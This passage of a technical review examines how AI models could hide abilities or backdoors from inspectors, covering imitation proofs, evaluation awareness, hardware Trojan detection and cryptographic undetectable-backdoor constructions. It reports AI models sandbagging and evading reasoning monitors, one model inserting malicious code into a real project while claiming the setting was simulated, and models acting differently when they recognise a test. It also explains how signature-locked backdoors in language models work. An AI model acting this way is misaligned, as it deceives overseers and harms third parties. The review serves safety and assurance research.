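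In general, an examinee can imitate a weaker one if it can distinguish every pair of inputs that the weaker one can. Let P_B(s) be what the stronger examinee B perceives when it receives input s, and P_C(s) what the weaker examinee C perceives. B can work out C's perception from its own by discarding detail, so P_C(s) = h(P_B(s)) for some function h. C's reply is some function E of what C perceives, so B can compute that reply, E(h(P_B(s))), for every input. If B gives these replies, no evaluator who sees only replies can tell the two apart, however capable the evaluator is. Mahran concludes that a safety case that uses only a model's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability has to assume the model's cooperation.

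The proof's one axiom is that a reply depends on the input only through what the examinee perceives, and that the same input always gets the same reply. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so Mahran counts the random seed as part of the input. If the tester can't hold the seed fixed, an examinee that confuses two inputs has at most a 1/4 chance of passing on both by luck, or 1/4^m if the tester repeats each input m times. The axiom also excludes examinees that remember earlier questions, as a model does within a conversation. Such examinees seem unlikely to be easier to test, since memory would only help a model keep its imitation consistent.

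A larger reservation is that the theorem shows an imitation exists without showing that any model could carry it out. B would have to know how C answers every question, including which ones C gets wrong and how. Existing locks fall far short of this, since prompts can break them. Li, Phuong and Siegel (2025) told models to sandbag while a monitor read their reasoning. By Mahran's account, the monitor approved 2–6% of otherwise successful attempts by models that didn't know about it, and 16–36% of those by models that did. Models that knew about the monitor evaded it much more often, but it still caught most of their attempts. In an assurance case, Mahran's result would be an undercutting defeater because it breaks the inference from "the model failed every test" to "the model lacks the ability", while leaving open how likely the model is to have the ability.

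The strict result is about one fixed examinee, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning. Changing the weights creates a different agent, as does adding noise or grafting, whereas a prompt is just more input. Methods that change the model can therefore expose something that no questioning of the original could. But when the fine-tuned model answers the biology questions, the regulator has, strictly speaking, learned only about the fine-tuned model, and still needs the comparison of learning speeds to draw a conclusion about the original. That inference is inductive, and the theorem neither supports it nor rules it out.

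### Models that recognise a test

To withhold an ability only on tests, a model has to recognise them, and the newest models state more often that they are being tested. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) treats this as a failure of both the model's alignment and the institute's security.

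Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. They edited the model's summary of its work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would do real harm, but it still attacked in every run they observed when they let it carry on with the task. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 never attacked in the runs they analysed, though its reasoning mentioned more often that this might be a test of its alignment, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replays because it recognised the simulation so often that they could not trust the results.

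Believing that it is being tested can make a model behave better or worse. Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated and used this to justify attacking, whereas models that suspected an alignment test generally held off. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction for test awareness. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is real, partly because some models write the same thing in actual use. Good behaviour from a model that has recognised the test is much weaker evidence, since an unsafe model might also behave well. These experiments tested conduct, but a model that can recognise such tests can presumably recognise tests of its knowledge too.

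Anthropic has tried to measure how common this is by reading models' internal activity during audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the readings connected recognition of a test to something the model did, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that, a reader can't tell whether to discount the audit slightly or almost entirely. In an earlier round of tests by AISI, neither of two Anthropic models spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

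One response is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes test runs that the models examined could not reliably tell from records of real use, though a later model may notice a difference that they missed. Hua and colleagues (2025) instead steered a model's activations so that it acted as though it were in ordinary use. Like fine-tuning, steering changes the model under test, so the tester then has to argue that the original would have behaved the same way.

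## Inspecting chip designs and manufactured chips

A hidden function may never activate during a test, but its circuitry has to be somewhere on the chip, so an inspector can look for that instead. This is much easier if the inspector knows what should be there. The inspector can then compare the chip with a *golden reference*, which is a copy or model of the design that engineers know to be clean. Any difference between the two needs an explanation.

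Companies rarely design a whole chip themselves. They buy ready-made blocks, such as a processor core or an encryption unit, usually as source code in a hardware language, and add their own. According to a project description on CPS-VO, a website for researchers, the bought-in share is 75% in typical electronics. Software turns the code into a network of logic gates and then into a *layout*, a file that gives the position of every shape on the chip. The company sends the layout to a foundry, which makes the chips and ships them. A Trojan could enter at any of these steps.

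| Stage | Who could add a Trojan | What an inspector can compare it with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bought-in design block | The supplier | A specification and a list of required properties, but seldom a golden reference |
| The company's own source code | An employee | The company's requirements |
| Gates and layout | An employee, or the design software | The source code |
| Manufacture | Someone who intercepts the layout, or the foundry | The layout |
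| Delivery | Anyone who handles the chips | The layout, or a chip known to be clean |

Bought-in blocks seldom have a golden reference because the supplier's version is usually the only one. The buyer could write an independent model of the block, but they bought it to avoid that kind of work. Hallman and colleagues say such models exist for a few critical blocks, such as processors that use RISC-V, a public instruction set.

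Even then, the comparison takes effort. *Evaluating Capabilities for Assurance of Third Party Intellectual Property* (Kammler, 2021) describes trials of inspection tools at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory. The checks showed that one open RISC-V processor did not always report an error when given an illegal instruction, because Sandia had an outdated copy. On another processor, the tool could not automatically extract the information it needed, and the team did not pursue it. Kammler treated the lack of a golden reference (a trusted version to compare against) as a fixed constraint for bought-in blocks in general.

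### Checking stated properties

Without a reference, an inspector can write down properties that the design must have and use a solver to prove them. Most have the form "if A, then B", such as "if the queue holds no items, the 'empty' signal is on". This is called *formal property checking*. A full proof covers every input and every state of the circuit, so a 128-bit trigger is no safer from it than an ordinary input. If the property is false, the solver produces an example that breaks it. (Some tools save time by checking only a limited number of steps, and these can miss a trigger that takes longer.)

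But the proof covers only what the properties mention. Designers deliberately leave a lot of behavior unspecified where it doesn't matter, such as the value on a data line when nothing is reading it. A Trojan that uses the line at those moments can leak data without violating any property.

Fern and Cheng, in *Evaluating Assertion Set Completeness to Expose Hardware Trojans and Verification Blindspots*, look for these gaps. They simulate the design with its existing tests and record, for each signal, when no property is checking it. A program condenses these moments into a short list of unverified conditions. A solver then works out whether the signal could do anything under each condition. An output is harmless if it stays at 0, stays at 1 or keeps its previous value, and an internal signal is harmless if changing it can't affect any output. Each condition belongs to one of three classes:

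- *A hole in the specification.* The signal matters under this condition, and someone forgot to write a property for it.
- *Malicious unspecified functionality.* The signal has no job to do under this condition, but a Trojan uses it to leak information.
- *Benign unspecified functionality.* The signal has no job to do, and nothing uses it.

The solver can clear the benign conditions, but an engineer has to decide whether each of the others is a mistake or a Trojan.

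Fern and Cheng first tried this on a small queue that stores up to 16 items. No property checked the output data under four conditions, and the solver found no problem under three of them. The fourth, when the queue is empty, exposed a bug. If one part of the chip read from the empty queue while another wrote to it, the first part got random data instead of the new item. The design did not handle this case, and its tests did not cover it. Fern and Cheng then planted a Trojan that copied incoming data to the output when nothing was reading from the queue, and the solver found an input that activated it.

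Fern and Cheng's larger trial used 48 properties that the chip designer ARM publishes for AXI4-Lite, a standard way of connecting the parts of a chip. A clean design had 31 unverified conditions, and the solver cleared 27 of them in 1.4 seconds. Two of the remaining four showed that stored data could appear on an output while the chip was being reset, and the other two were false alarms. They then planted a Trojan that let two parts of the chip exchange data secretly. The Trojan broke none of the 48 properties in simulation, but the analysis flagged the signals it used.

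The method examines only signals whose behavior at least one property already specifies, so it would skip a signal that nobody thought to write a property for. It also relies on simulation to check the properties, and a rarely triggered Trojan could violate one without any simulated test showing it. The original properties therefore still need proofs where feasible.

### Proofs that come with the design

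A buyer can also ask the supplier to prove that a design has certain security properties. Under *proof-carrying hardware*, the buyer sends the supplier a specification and a list of these properties, and the supplier returns the design with the proof. The buyer then runs the proof through a checker. Checking is quick even if the proof was hard to find, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier, because the checker would reject a faulty proof. *Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* adapted this idea from software to bought-in design blocks. *Pre-Silicon Security Verification and Validation* describes a version in which the buyer also translates the delivered code into the checker's language, so that the proof applies to the code the buyer received.

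Much of this work concerns information flow. Each signal in the circuit gets a sensitivity tag as well as its ordinary value. An encryption key starts out tagged as sensitive, and rules determine how tags spread between signals. The supplier proves that no sensitive information reaches an output where it shouldn't appear. Researchers have done this for circuits that carry out DES and AES, two standard encryption methods.

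Such a proof can be correct even if the design contains a Trojan. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) warn in *Design for Assurance* that information-flow proofs may miss a Trojan that shuts the chip down, because it leaks nothing. A Trojan could also leak the key through the chip's power consumption, which isn't one of the signals in the proof. Guo and colleagues say that a complete set of properties can ensure that a design is trustworthy, but the buyer then has to know that the set is complete. The bank had the same difficulty with its list of ways to plant a backdoor.

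The proof also applies only to the version of the design that the buyer checked. After the source code stage, engineers usually add *scan chains*, circuitry that lets testers read a chip's internal state. Guo and colleagues report a formal proof that adding scan chains can break the secrecy property. A chip could therefore leak secret data even if its source code has a valid secrecy proof.

For one kind of circuit, inspectors can avoid listing properties at all. Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators*, consider circuits whose answer to one input never depends on earlier inputs, as is true of many encryption units. They compare the design with itself:

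1. The solver takes two copies of the design and feeds both the same inputs.
2. It may start each copy in any internal state. In one copy, earlier inputs may already have triggered a Trojan, while in the other it is still dormant.
3. It tries to prove that every signal the inputs can affect will be the same in both copies. A difference may be the effect of a Trojan.
4. A separate check lists any signals the inputs can't affect, so that an engineer can inspect them.

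If the copies always agree and the list is empty, the code contains no Trojan that depends on a sequence of earlier events, however long the sequence. Duque Antón and colleagues found all the Trojans of this type in TrustHUB's accelerator designs. But a Trojan triggered by the current input alone would make both copies misbehave in the same way, so detecting it requires other methods. The comparison also doesn't suit a general-purpose processor, whose correct behavior depends on earlier instructions.

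### Scanning for suspicious code

Many buyers have neither a reference nor the expertise to write properties. OneSpin sells an automated check for these buyers, which they can add to their existing design process. It scans source code for structures that Trojans tend to use, such as a counter that activates a function when it reaches a set value. Engineers from OneSpin and the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that works on space and defence projects, ran it on 90 designs, some with Trojans and some without. It missed the Trojans in 10 designs and raised fewer than 100 false alarms about triggers across all 90.

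Hallman and colleagues don't say how many of the 90 designs contained Trojans, so readers can't calculate a detection rate from the 10 misses. In a smaller but more informative part of the evaluation, Aerospace put nine Trojans of its own into three realistic designs, and the tool found only one of the nine. The Trojans it missed in the full set tended to count ordinary events, using code that looked much like legitimate code. A stricter scan might catch them but would also flag many harmless counters.

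A poster about the same work says the tool "cannot prove absence of all functional Trojans". The paper claims only that a scan can rule out the classes of trigger and payload it looks for. The misses cast some doubt even on this claim, because event counters were among the trigger types Aerospace tested.

Sandia had a similar experience. Kammler reports that OneSpin's more basic checks took 20 minutes on the lowest setting and more than a day and a half on the highest, and the team wondered when it would be done. Kammler concluded that automatic checks save time but shouldn't be used to decide when an inspection is finished.

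Once the company accepts the source code, it can use that code as the reference for later stages. In *equivalence checking*, a solver looks for any input that makes the source code and the gate-level circuit give different outputs. If it can prove that none exists, the design software hasn't changed what the circuit does. The solver can run out of time or memory on large blocks and complicated arithmetic, although Guo and colleagues report that algebraic methods have verified some multipliers with inputs of up to 163 bits in a few hours. Equivalence checking won't detect a Trojan that was already in the accepted source code, because the gate-level circuit will contain it too.

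### Measuring finished chips

Once the company sends the layout to the foundry, it can no longer control what happens to it. Designers can try to make a layout harder to tamper with. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 chip designers in four teams tried to protect their layouts from three expert attackers, but even the best-optimised layouts had weaknesses the attackers could exploit. The company therefore has good reason to check the chips it gets back.

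A *side-channel comparison* checks manufactured chips for hidden circuitry without damaging them. Extra circuitry may draw power, slow down a signal, or change a chip's heat or radio emissions. Inspectors measure these effects and compare them with measurements from a golden chip, which is one known to be clean. They could get these reference measurements by testing a few samples and then taking those apart to confirm that they are clean. Comparing untested chips with each other wouldn't be enough, since the foundry may have put the same Trojan in all of them.

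Small differences in manufacturing make some chips run slightly faster or use slightly more power than others, which makes a Trojan's effect hard to detect. If the power consumption of clean chips typically varies by 2% and a Trojan adds 0.01%, the Trojan's effect is 200 times smaller than the normal variation. A high reading almost certainly comes from a clean chip that uses a bit more power. Repeating the measurement reduces the instrument's error but not the variation between chips.

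*Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) gives a rough limit for side-channel analysis, which can typically detect a Trojan only if it is at least a ten-thousandth to a thousandth of the size of the design. Chips are made of *standard cells*, small ready-made circuits that each do a simple logical operation. On a chip with 1.5 million cells, a Trojan would need between 150 and 1,500 cells to be detectable. Methods have changed since 2015, and researchers are trying to do without a golden chip. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026), for example, uses electromagnetic measurements. But a Trojan that replaces a few cells with others of the same size may have almost no measurable effect.

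### Comparing images with the layout

An electron microscope can show individual cells, so inspectors can compare the chip with its layout one cell at a time. Puschner, Moos and colleagues reported the best public trial of this in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips from successive generations of manufacturing, known from oldest to newest as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres.

A red team planted changes, and a blue team had to find them without knowing what or where they were. The chips already existed, so the red team altered the design files instead. Each chip then differed from its layout, just as it would if a foundry had altered the chip. Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips, made the edits, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The red team made ten changes per chip at random positions. Four made it look as though the foundry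 had replaced filler with a logic cell, and six as though it had replaced one logic cell with another.

The blue team ground and etched away the back of each chip to expose the lowest layer, where the cells are. The team then took thousands of images, lined them up with the layout and cropped out the image of each cell. The metal connections inside a logic cell appear as bright dots, so dots where the layout showed filler suggested an added cell. To find replaced cells, the team used software to compare each cell with another that had the same label in the layout.

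| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, with 517 false alarms, or about one per 6,600 cells. That is few enough for a person to look at each one. Dust and debris caused 161 of the false alarms. On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dust or a hair can cover a whole row of cells.

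All three misses were replaced cells on that newest chip. With only six replacements, the true detection rate there could be anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A Trojan that needed several replaced cells would be easier to detect. If inspectors had an independent 50% chance of catching each cell, they would have an 87.5% chance of catching at least one of three. An attacker wouldn't choose cells at random, though, so the real chance could be much lower.

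In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) applied a new method to the same images. They combined 50 examples of each type of cell to get a reliable pattern of dots, then flagged any cell that fitted another type's pattern better than its own type's. This found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the blue team had missed, but the test was no longer blind. False alarms about replaced cells fell from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip, but rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip because bright flaws in the images looked like dots. Dorschel and colleagues suggest using the old and new methods together.

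Some alterations do not show up in these images, and an attacker would prefer those to the random changes the red team made. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that designers of sensitive chips avoid the cell types that are hardest to tell apart. In a 28-nanometre processor design, avoiding them increased area by only 0.013% and power consumption by only 0.022%.

Imaging also destroys the chip, so inspectors can only examine a sample. One chip may be enough if the foundry put the Trojan in every copy. If only some copies contain it, the rule of three applies again. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the chips have the Trojan, inspectors would need to examine about 300 at random and find nothing, even if the inspection never missed a Trojan. Imaging took an average of 36 hours per chip in Puschner and colleagues' study, so 300 chips would take one microscope about 15 months. They examined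 areas of only one to two square millimetres. At the rate for the 28-nanometre chip, imaging 100 square millimetres would take about five months.

Puschner and colleagues assume that the layout is free of Trojans. If a bought-in block contained a Trojan, the layout contains it too, and the images of the chip will still match. A match therefore supports the claim that the chip was not altered at the foundry or during delivery. Assurance about the block's supplier still depends on the weaker checks of the source code.

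Within those limits, the evidence can be much stronger than a clean test run, however rare the trigger is, because the cells that make up the Trojan are on the chip whether or not it ever activates. The layout also specifies what should be in every position, whereas no file specifies what each weight of a trained model should be. The blue team had 3.4 million positions to check, and its software took two to five hours per chip once the images were ready. To escape a complete comparison, a Trojan has to fit into those positions without visibly changing any of them, which leaves an attacker far fewer options than choosing a rare trigger does.

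## Proofs that a backdoor can escape inspection of a model

An inspector examining the bank's classifier has no equivalent of a chip's layout to compare it with. Training starts from random numbers, so an honest company that trained the classifier twice on the same data would get two different sets of weights. The inspector can only ask whether the weights look like the product of honest training. Cryptographers have defined this question precisely and proved that, for some kinds of model, no feasible inspection can answer it.

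### Undetectability as a game

The definition takes the form of a game between a referee and an auditor.

1. The referee tosses a coin. On heads, they train a model honestly with an agreed training algorithm. On tails, they use the attacker's version, which produces a model with a backdoor and a secret key that activates it.
2. The referee gives the model to the auditor and keeps the key.
3. The auditor examines the model and answers "clean" or "backdoored".

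The auditor knows the training algorithm and the attacker's general method. The auditor's *advantage* is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, d − f. It is 0 for an auditor who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. The game has black-box and white-box versions, and in the strongest white-box results the auditor gets the training data as well as the weights.

A backdoor is *computationally undetectable* if every efficient auditor has an advantage close to zero. An auditor is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The weights may contain enough evidence to reveal the backdoor, but extracting it would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. These results describe what happens as models grow and rarely give a number for a model of a particular size.

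A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage close to zero. This depends on the *total variation distance* between the honest models and the backdoored ones, which is the largest advantage that any test could have:

distance = max over all tests of [Pr(test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(test flags an honest model)]

Both definitions are relative to a training algorithm, so a backdoor that is hard to detect among the models one algorithm produces might be easy to detect among those of another.

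### An auditor who can only ask questions

One theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues applies to every kind of model, provided the auditor can only query it. It relies on *digital signatures*. Someone with a private key can sign any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly forge one without the private key. The backdoored model returns the attacker's chosen output for any input that contains a valid signature, and the original model's answer for every other input.

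An auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. Having the design doesn't help, because knowing a public key doesn't enable anyone to sign. The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. This is among the weakest assumptions cryptographers make.

The backdoor is also *non-replicable*. Even if the bank's investigators collected a hundred applications that had used it, they couldn't construct another application that uses it. This suits an attacker who wants to sell each approval separately.

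The weakness of this construction is that the model has to contain the machinery for checking signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide. An inspector with the weights might recognise this machinery and realise that the model has a backdoor. That would be reason enough to reject the model, even without knowing any input that activates the backdoor.

### An auditor who can read every weight

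Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box theorem applies to a simpler kind of classifier that uses *random Fourier features*. It has one hidden layer, in which each unit computes the cosine of a weighted sum of the inputs. The weights in these sums are random and stay fixed, so training only adjusts how the cosines are combined into a yes or a no.

The attacker draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution, built around a secret key s. For almost every unit with weights g, the weighted sum ⟨g, s⟩ is very close to half of an odd number. Adding s to an input x therefore shifts each cosine by half a turn (b is a random offset):

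cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

Every cosine changes sign, so their weighted total does too, and a refusal becomes an approval.

An auditor would have to solve problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, to tell these weights from ordinary random ones. Encryption meant to withstand quantum computers relies on the same kind of problem. If these problems are as hard as cryptographers think, no efficient auditor can detect the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues outline a similar result for one-layer networks that use ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. It relies on the difficulty of *sparse PCA*, the problem of detecting that data are slightly more spread out along one hidden direction involving only a few coordinates.

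In both cases the attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Proof that the training company followed the algorithm exactly therefore does not rule out a backdoor in the classifier, unless the proof also covers where the random numbers came from.

The theorem also limits what anyone can certify. Suppose that a training method always produced classifiers that no small change to an input could fool, and that an efficient checker was used to certify them. If an attacker had an undetectable backdoor for that method, the checker would certify the backdoored classifiers almost as often as the sound ones. It could avoid certifying backdoored classifiers only by rejecting nearly all the sound ones too.

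The proof covers a narrow class of models, though, and most modern networks have many layers, all of which are trained. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoor would survive if someone later trained the first layer. The backdoor is also easy to copy, because anyone who sees an application before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get the key.

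In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) needed only two standard Python libraries to build the backdoor. They detected no difference between backdoored and clean models in either weights or outputs. They didn't try to reproduce the lattice argument, so their result shows only that common statistical tests miss the backdoor, which is a much weaker claim than the theorem's.

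### Whether the key is worth having

Many classifiers have *adversarial examples*, which are inputs changed slightly to get a wrong answer. If outsiders can find these easily, an undetectable backdoor with a secret key adds little. Goldwasser and colleagues argued that their backdoor needs much smaller changes than natural adversarial examples do. But Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that an outsider without the key can efficiently do better than the key's owner on the random Fourier features classifier. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn.

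The outsider's method must also work on honest classifiers of this type. Otherwise an auditor could tell honest classifiers from backdoored ones by testing whether the method works on them, which the theorem rules out. So a bank that bought one of these classifiers would be vulnerable to the method even if the company had been honest, and searching for a backdoor wouldn't fix that.

Bogdanov and colleagues therefore measure a backdoor's *strength* by comparing its owner with everyone else. Their backdoor makes different inputs look the same to the network, so what counts is how close together two outputs are:

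strength = (smallest gap an efficient outsider can produce) / (largest gap the key's owner ever gets)

Above 1, the key gives its owner something nobody else can feasibly get. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that attackers could use such pairs of inputs to cause false or missed matches in sensitive systems.

### A backdoor that more computing power won't find

In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, an input is a list of n whole numbers, and the first layer multiplies it by a random matrix A to get a shorter list of m numbers. The trainer has a secret list z of +1s and −1s for which Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input x barely changes what the later layers receive, since A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax.

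Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, they prove two things:

- The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks is at most about √(m/n).
- The strength of the backdoor is at least about 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)), where β measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances.

The more the first layer compresses its input, the better both results are for the attacker. The guarantee about strength depends on lattice problems being hard, but the one about distance needs no such assumption.

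An auditor with unlimited computing power could try every possible z and still not be able to tell whether a network is backdoored, because an honest matrix almost certainly has lists like this too. There are 2^n candidates, so some give a result very near zero by chance, though finding one isn't feasible in practice. The main difference is whether the trainer knows such a list, and the auditor can't learn that from the file. A claim that a network like this has no backdoor is therefore a claim about how the matrix was made, and it needs provenance evidence.

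Planting z leaves a faint trace in the matrix, lowering the expected sum of its squared entries by about m from mn. The sum has a standard deviation of about √(2mn), so the shift is about √(m/2n) standard deviations. If n is 200 times m, the shift is a twentieth of a standard deviation, and a test based on this sum gives the auditor an advantage of about 2%. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can do better than this one by more than a constant and a logarithmic factor.

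The theorem applies only to networks that meet three constraints:

- *The first layer is random and stays that way.* It has to compress the input, and training can't change it.
- *The later layers roughly preserve distances.* They can't compress any further, so the network can't end in a yes or a no.
- *The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range.* Pixel values qualify, for example.

The bank's classifier does not meet the second constraint because it reduces an application to a single decision. Bogdanov and colleagues had the same problem in their demonstration on small pictures of clothing. Their network produced an *embedding*, a list of numbers for other software to compare or classify.

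Even for networks that qualify, the theorem may guarantee little at realistic sizes. The clothing network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the distance bound is √(256/784), or about 0.57. That leaves a lot of room for detection, and the guaranteed strength is below 1.

Bogdanov and colleagues got much stronger results in their experiments. With n = 100 and m = 10, the key produced a gap of about 10^−10, while the best of three search methods got no lower than 0.03. But they acknowledge that a backdoor this strong is no longer statistically undetectable. They think efficient auditors may still be unable to find it, but nobody has proved this. They also leave working out the distance for any specific network to future work.

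### The most an audit can achieve

Suppose that someone did calculate the distance for a particular kind of network, and call it e. Any audit, even one that combines many tools and experts, ends up flagging some models and passing others, so it counts as a test in the definition of distance. It follows that

d ≤ f + e

In the earlier example, the bank puts the chance of a backdoor at 1% and its check wrongly flags 5% of clean classifiers. If e is also 5%, the check can catch at most 10% of the backdoored ones. Out of 10,000 classifiers, 100 would have a backdoor and at least 90 of those would pass, along with 9,405 of the 9,900 clean ones. So at least 90 of the 9,495 that pass, or about 0.95%, would have a backdoor, compared with 0.42% for the check that caught 60% of backdoored classifiers. If the bank had initially put the chance of a backdoor at 30%, it would still be at least 28.9% after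 a pass.

A flag is also weak evidence of a backdoor. The check would flag up to 10 backdoored classifiers and 495 clean ones, so at most 2% of the flagged classifiers would be backdoored.

Running more tests on the same classifier can't overcome the limit, since all the tests together are still one audit, but examining more classifiers might. If the company independently trained 20 classifiers for the bank and put a backdoor in every one, the distance between the honest and dishonest batches could be up to 20 times as large as for a single classifier. With e at 5%, the bound would then rule nothing out, and an audit of the whole batch might succeed.

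The same inequality holds for computational undetectability if the auditor is efficient and e is the largest advantage an efficient auditor can have. For large enough models e is tiny, but the proofs don't establish how large a model must be. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable, since some methods of disabling backdoors don't require finding them first.

### From special networks to models in use

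In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues published the proof that comes closest to covering language models. It uses *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way of scrambling programs so that if two programs of the same size do the same thing, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in this proof, even the models without backdoors must contain scrambled circuits, and that the scrambling is far too inefficient to use in practice. The proof shows that a backdoor can hide among obfuscated models, but a buyer who wasn't expecting an obfuscated model could reject one simply because it is obfuscated.

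Two papers from May 2026 deal with image classifiers used in practice. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) plant a backdoor in the last few layers of a trained classifier and hide it under random noise. Assuming that sparse PCA is hard, they prove that no efficient auditor can tell the result from a copy of the clean classifier with only the noise added, except by a margin that shrinks to zero as the layers get wider. They don't say how fast.

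They consider the noisy copy a fair comparison because it gives the same answers as the original on nearly all inputs, so a sound backdoor detector should pass it. But an auditor can reject a model for signs of tampering without deciding whether it has a backdoor. Honest developers have little reason to add this noise, so a test for it would catch the backdoored classifiers and cause few false alarms. The theorem doesn't rule out such a test. If the original file is public, the auditor can compare the model with it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also object that training wouldn't naturally produce the noisy copy.

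On photographs in ten categories, Choudhary and colleagues' trigger worked between 93.5% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the type of network. Three published detectors had an average advantage of just 0.12. But on pictures of house numbers, one type of network fell from 94.3% accuracy to an average of 85.2% when it had the backdoor, while the noisy copy stayed at 94.3%. An auditor could often tell those two apart by measuring accuracy, as the bank did first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about ever wider layers, but it means the theorem didn't protect this backdoor at the size they tested. Vision transformers, a newer type of network, lost no more than 1.4 points and would be much harder to catch this way.

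Eggen and colleagues plant a backdoor by strengthening an internal direction that a trained network already uses to separate one class from another, such as ships from trucks. They conjecture that an auditor can't tell the altered network from a clean one, because nobody knows exactly how trained weights should be distributed, and the network could easily have learned the strengthened direction in training. They say they have no proof, and their conjecture assumes that the auditor has no clean model to compare with and can't train one.

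The triggers worked between 85% and 100% of the time on backdoored networks. The same triggers worked on clean networks between 0% and 96% of the time, depending on the pair of classes. Near the top of that range, the backdoor added almost nothing to an existing weakness.

| Result | Models covered | What is proved | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any | No efficient auditor can find it through queries | Whether it can be hidden from someone who reads the weights |
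| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer with untrained random weights | No efficient auditor can find it, even with all the weights | Whether it survives further training |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks that meet the three constraints | No auditor at all has more than a small advantage when compression is high | The distance for any specific network |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Networks and language models that contain obfuscated circuits | No efficient auditor can find it, even with all the weights | Whether anything similar holds for ordinary models |
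| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | No efficient auditor can tell it from a noisy copy once the layers are wide enough | Whether it can hide among untouched models |
| Eggen and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Nothing about detection | The conjecture itself |

### Control over answers and hidden abilities

The white-box backdoors for classifiers and embedding networks let the key's owner control a model's answers, for example by turning a refusal into an approval or making the model treat two pictures as alike. A regulator worried about biological weapons has to find out whether a model contains knowledge that its answers don't reveal. Neither the random numbers drawn before training nor the faint pattern added to the last few layers contains any knowledge of biology. That knowledge would have to be in the trained weights, and these proofs don't show that an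 attacker could conceal it there.

A backdoor could still lock an ability, because the signature argument doesn't depend on what the model does after it accepts a signature. A developer could, in principle, build a language model that behaves like a weak one until a prompt contains a valid signature, and then answers with its full ability. Prompting broke many of the password locks that researchers have tested, but it could not feasibly break this one. According to Eggen and colleagues, Draguns and colleagues built backdoors for language models in 2024 that no efficient attacker can activate without the key, even with all the weights. Those backdoors aren't fully hidden from someone who reads the weights, so an inspector might notice them. Fine-tuning might also bring out the ability, since the signature theorem covers only queries to the model, not changes to it.

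These proofs do not cover an ability that arose in training without anyone planning it, because the honestly trained model used for comparison can have it too.

### How often it happens

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk of a backdoor. That is reasonable advice for the kinds of model their proofs cover, but the proofs only show what a trainer could do. The user still needs to estimate how likely the trainer was to do it, and can base that estimate on the trainer's motives, who had access to the training process, and any records of the training.

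Audits of many models wouldn't provide the estimate either. Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 models from different trainers, with the same 5% false-alarm rate and 5% distance. It should expect about 50 flags if none of the models has a backdoor, and at most 55 if 100 of them do. Chance alone would typically move the count by about 7 in either direction, so the regulator couldn't tell whether a tenth of the models had backdoors or none did.

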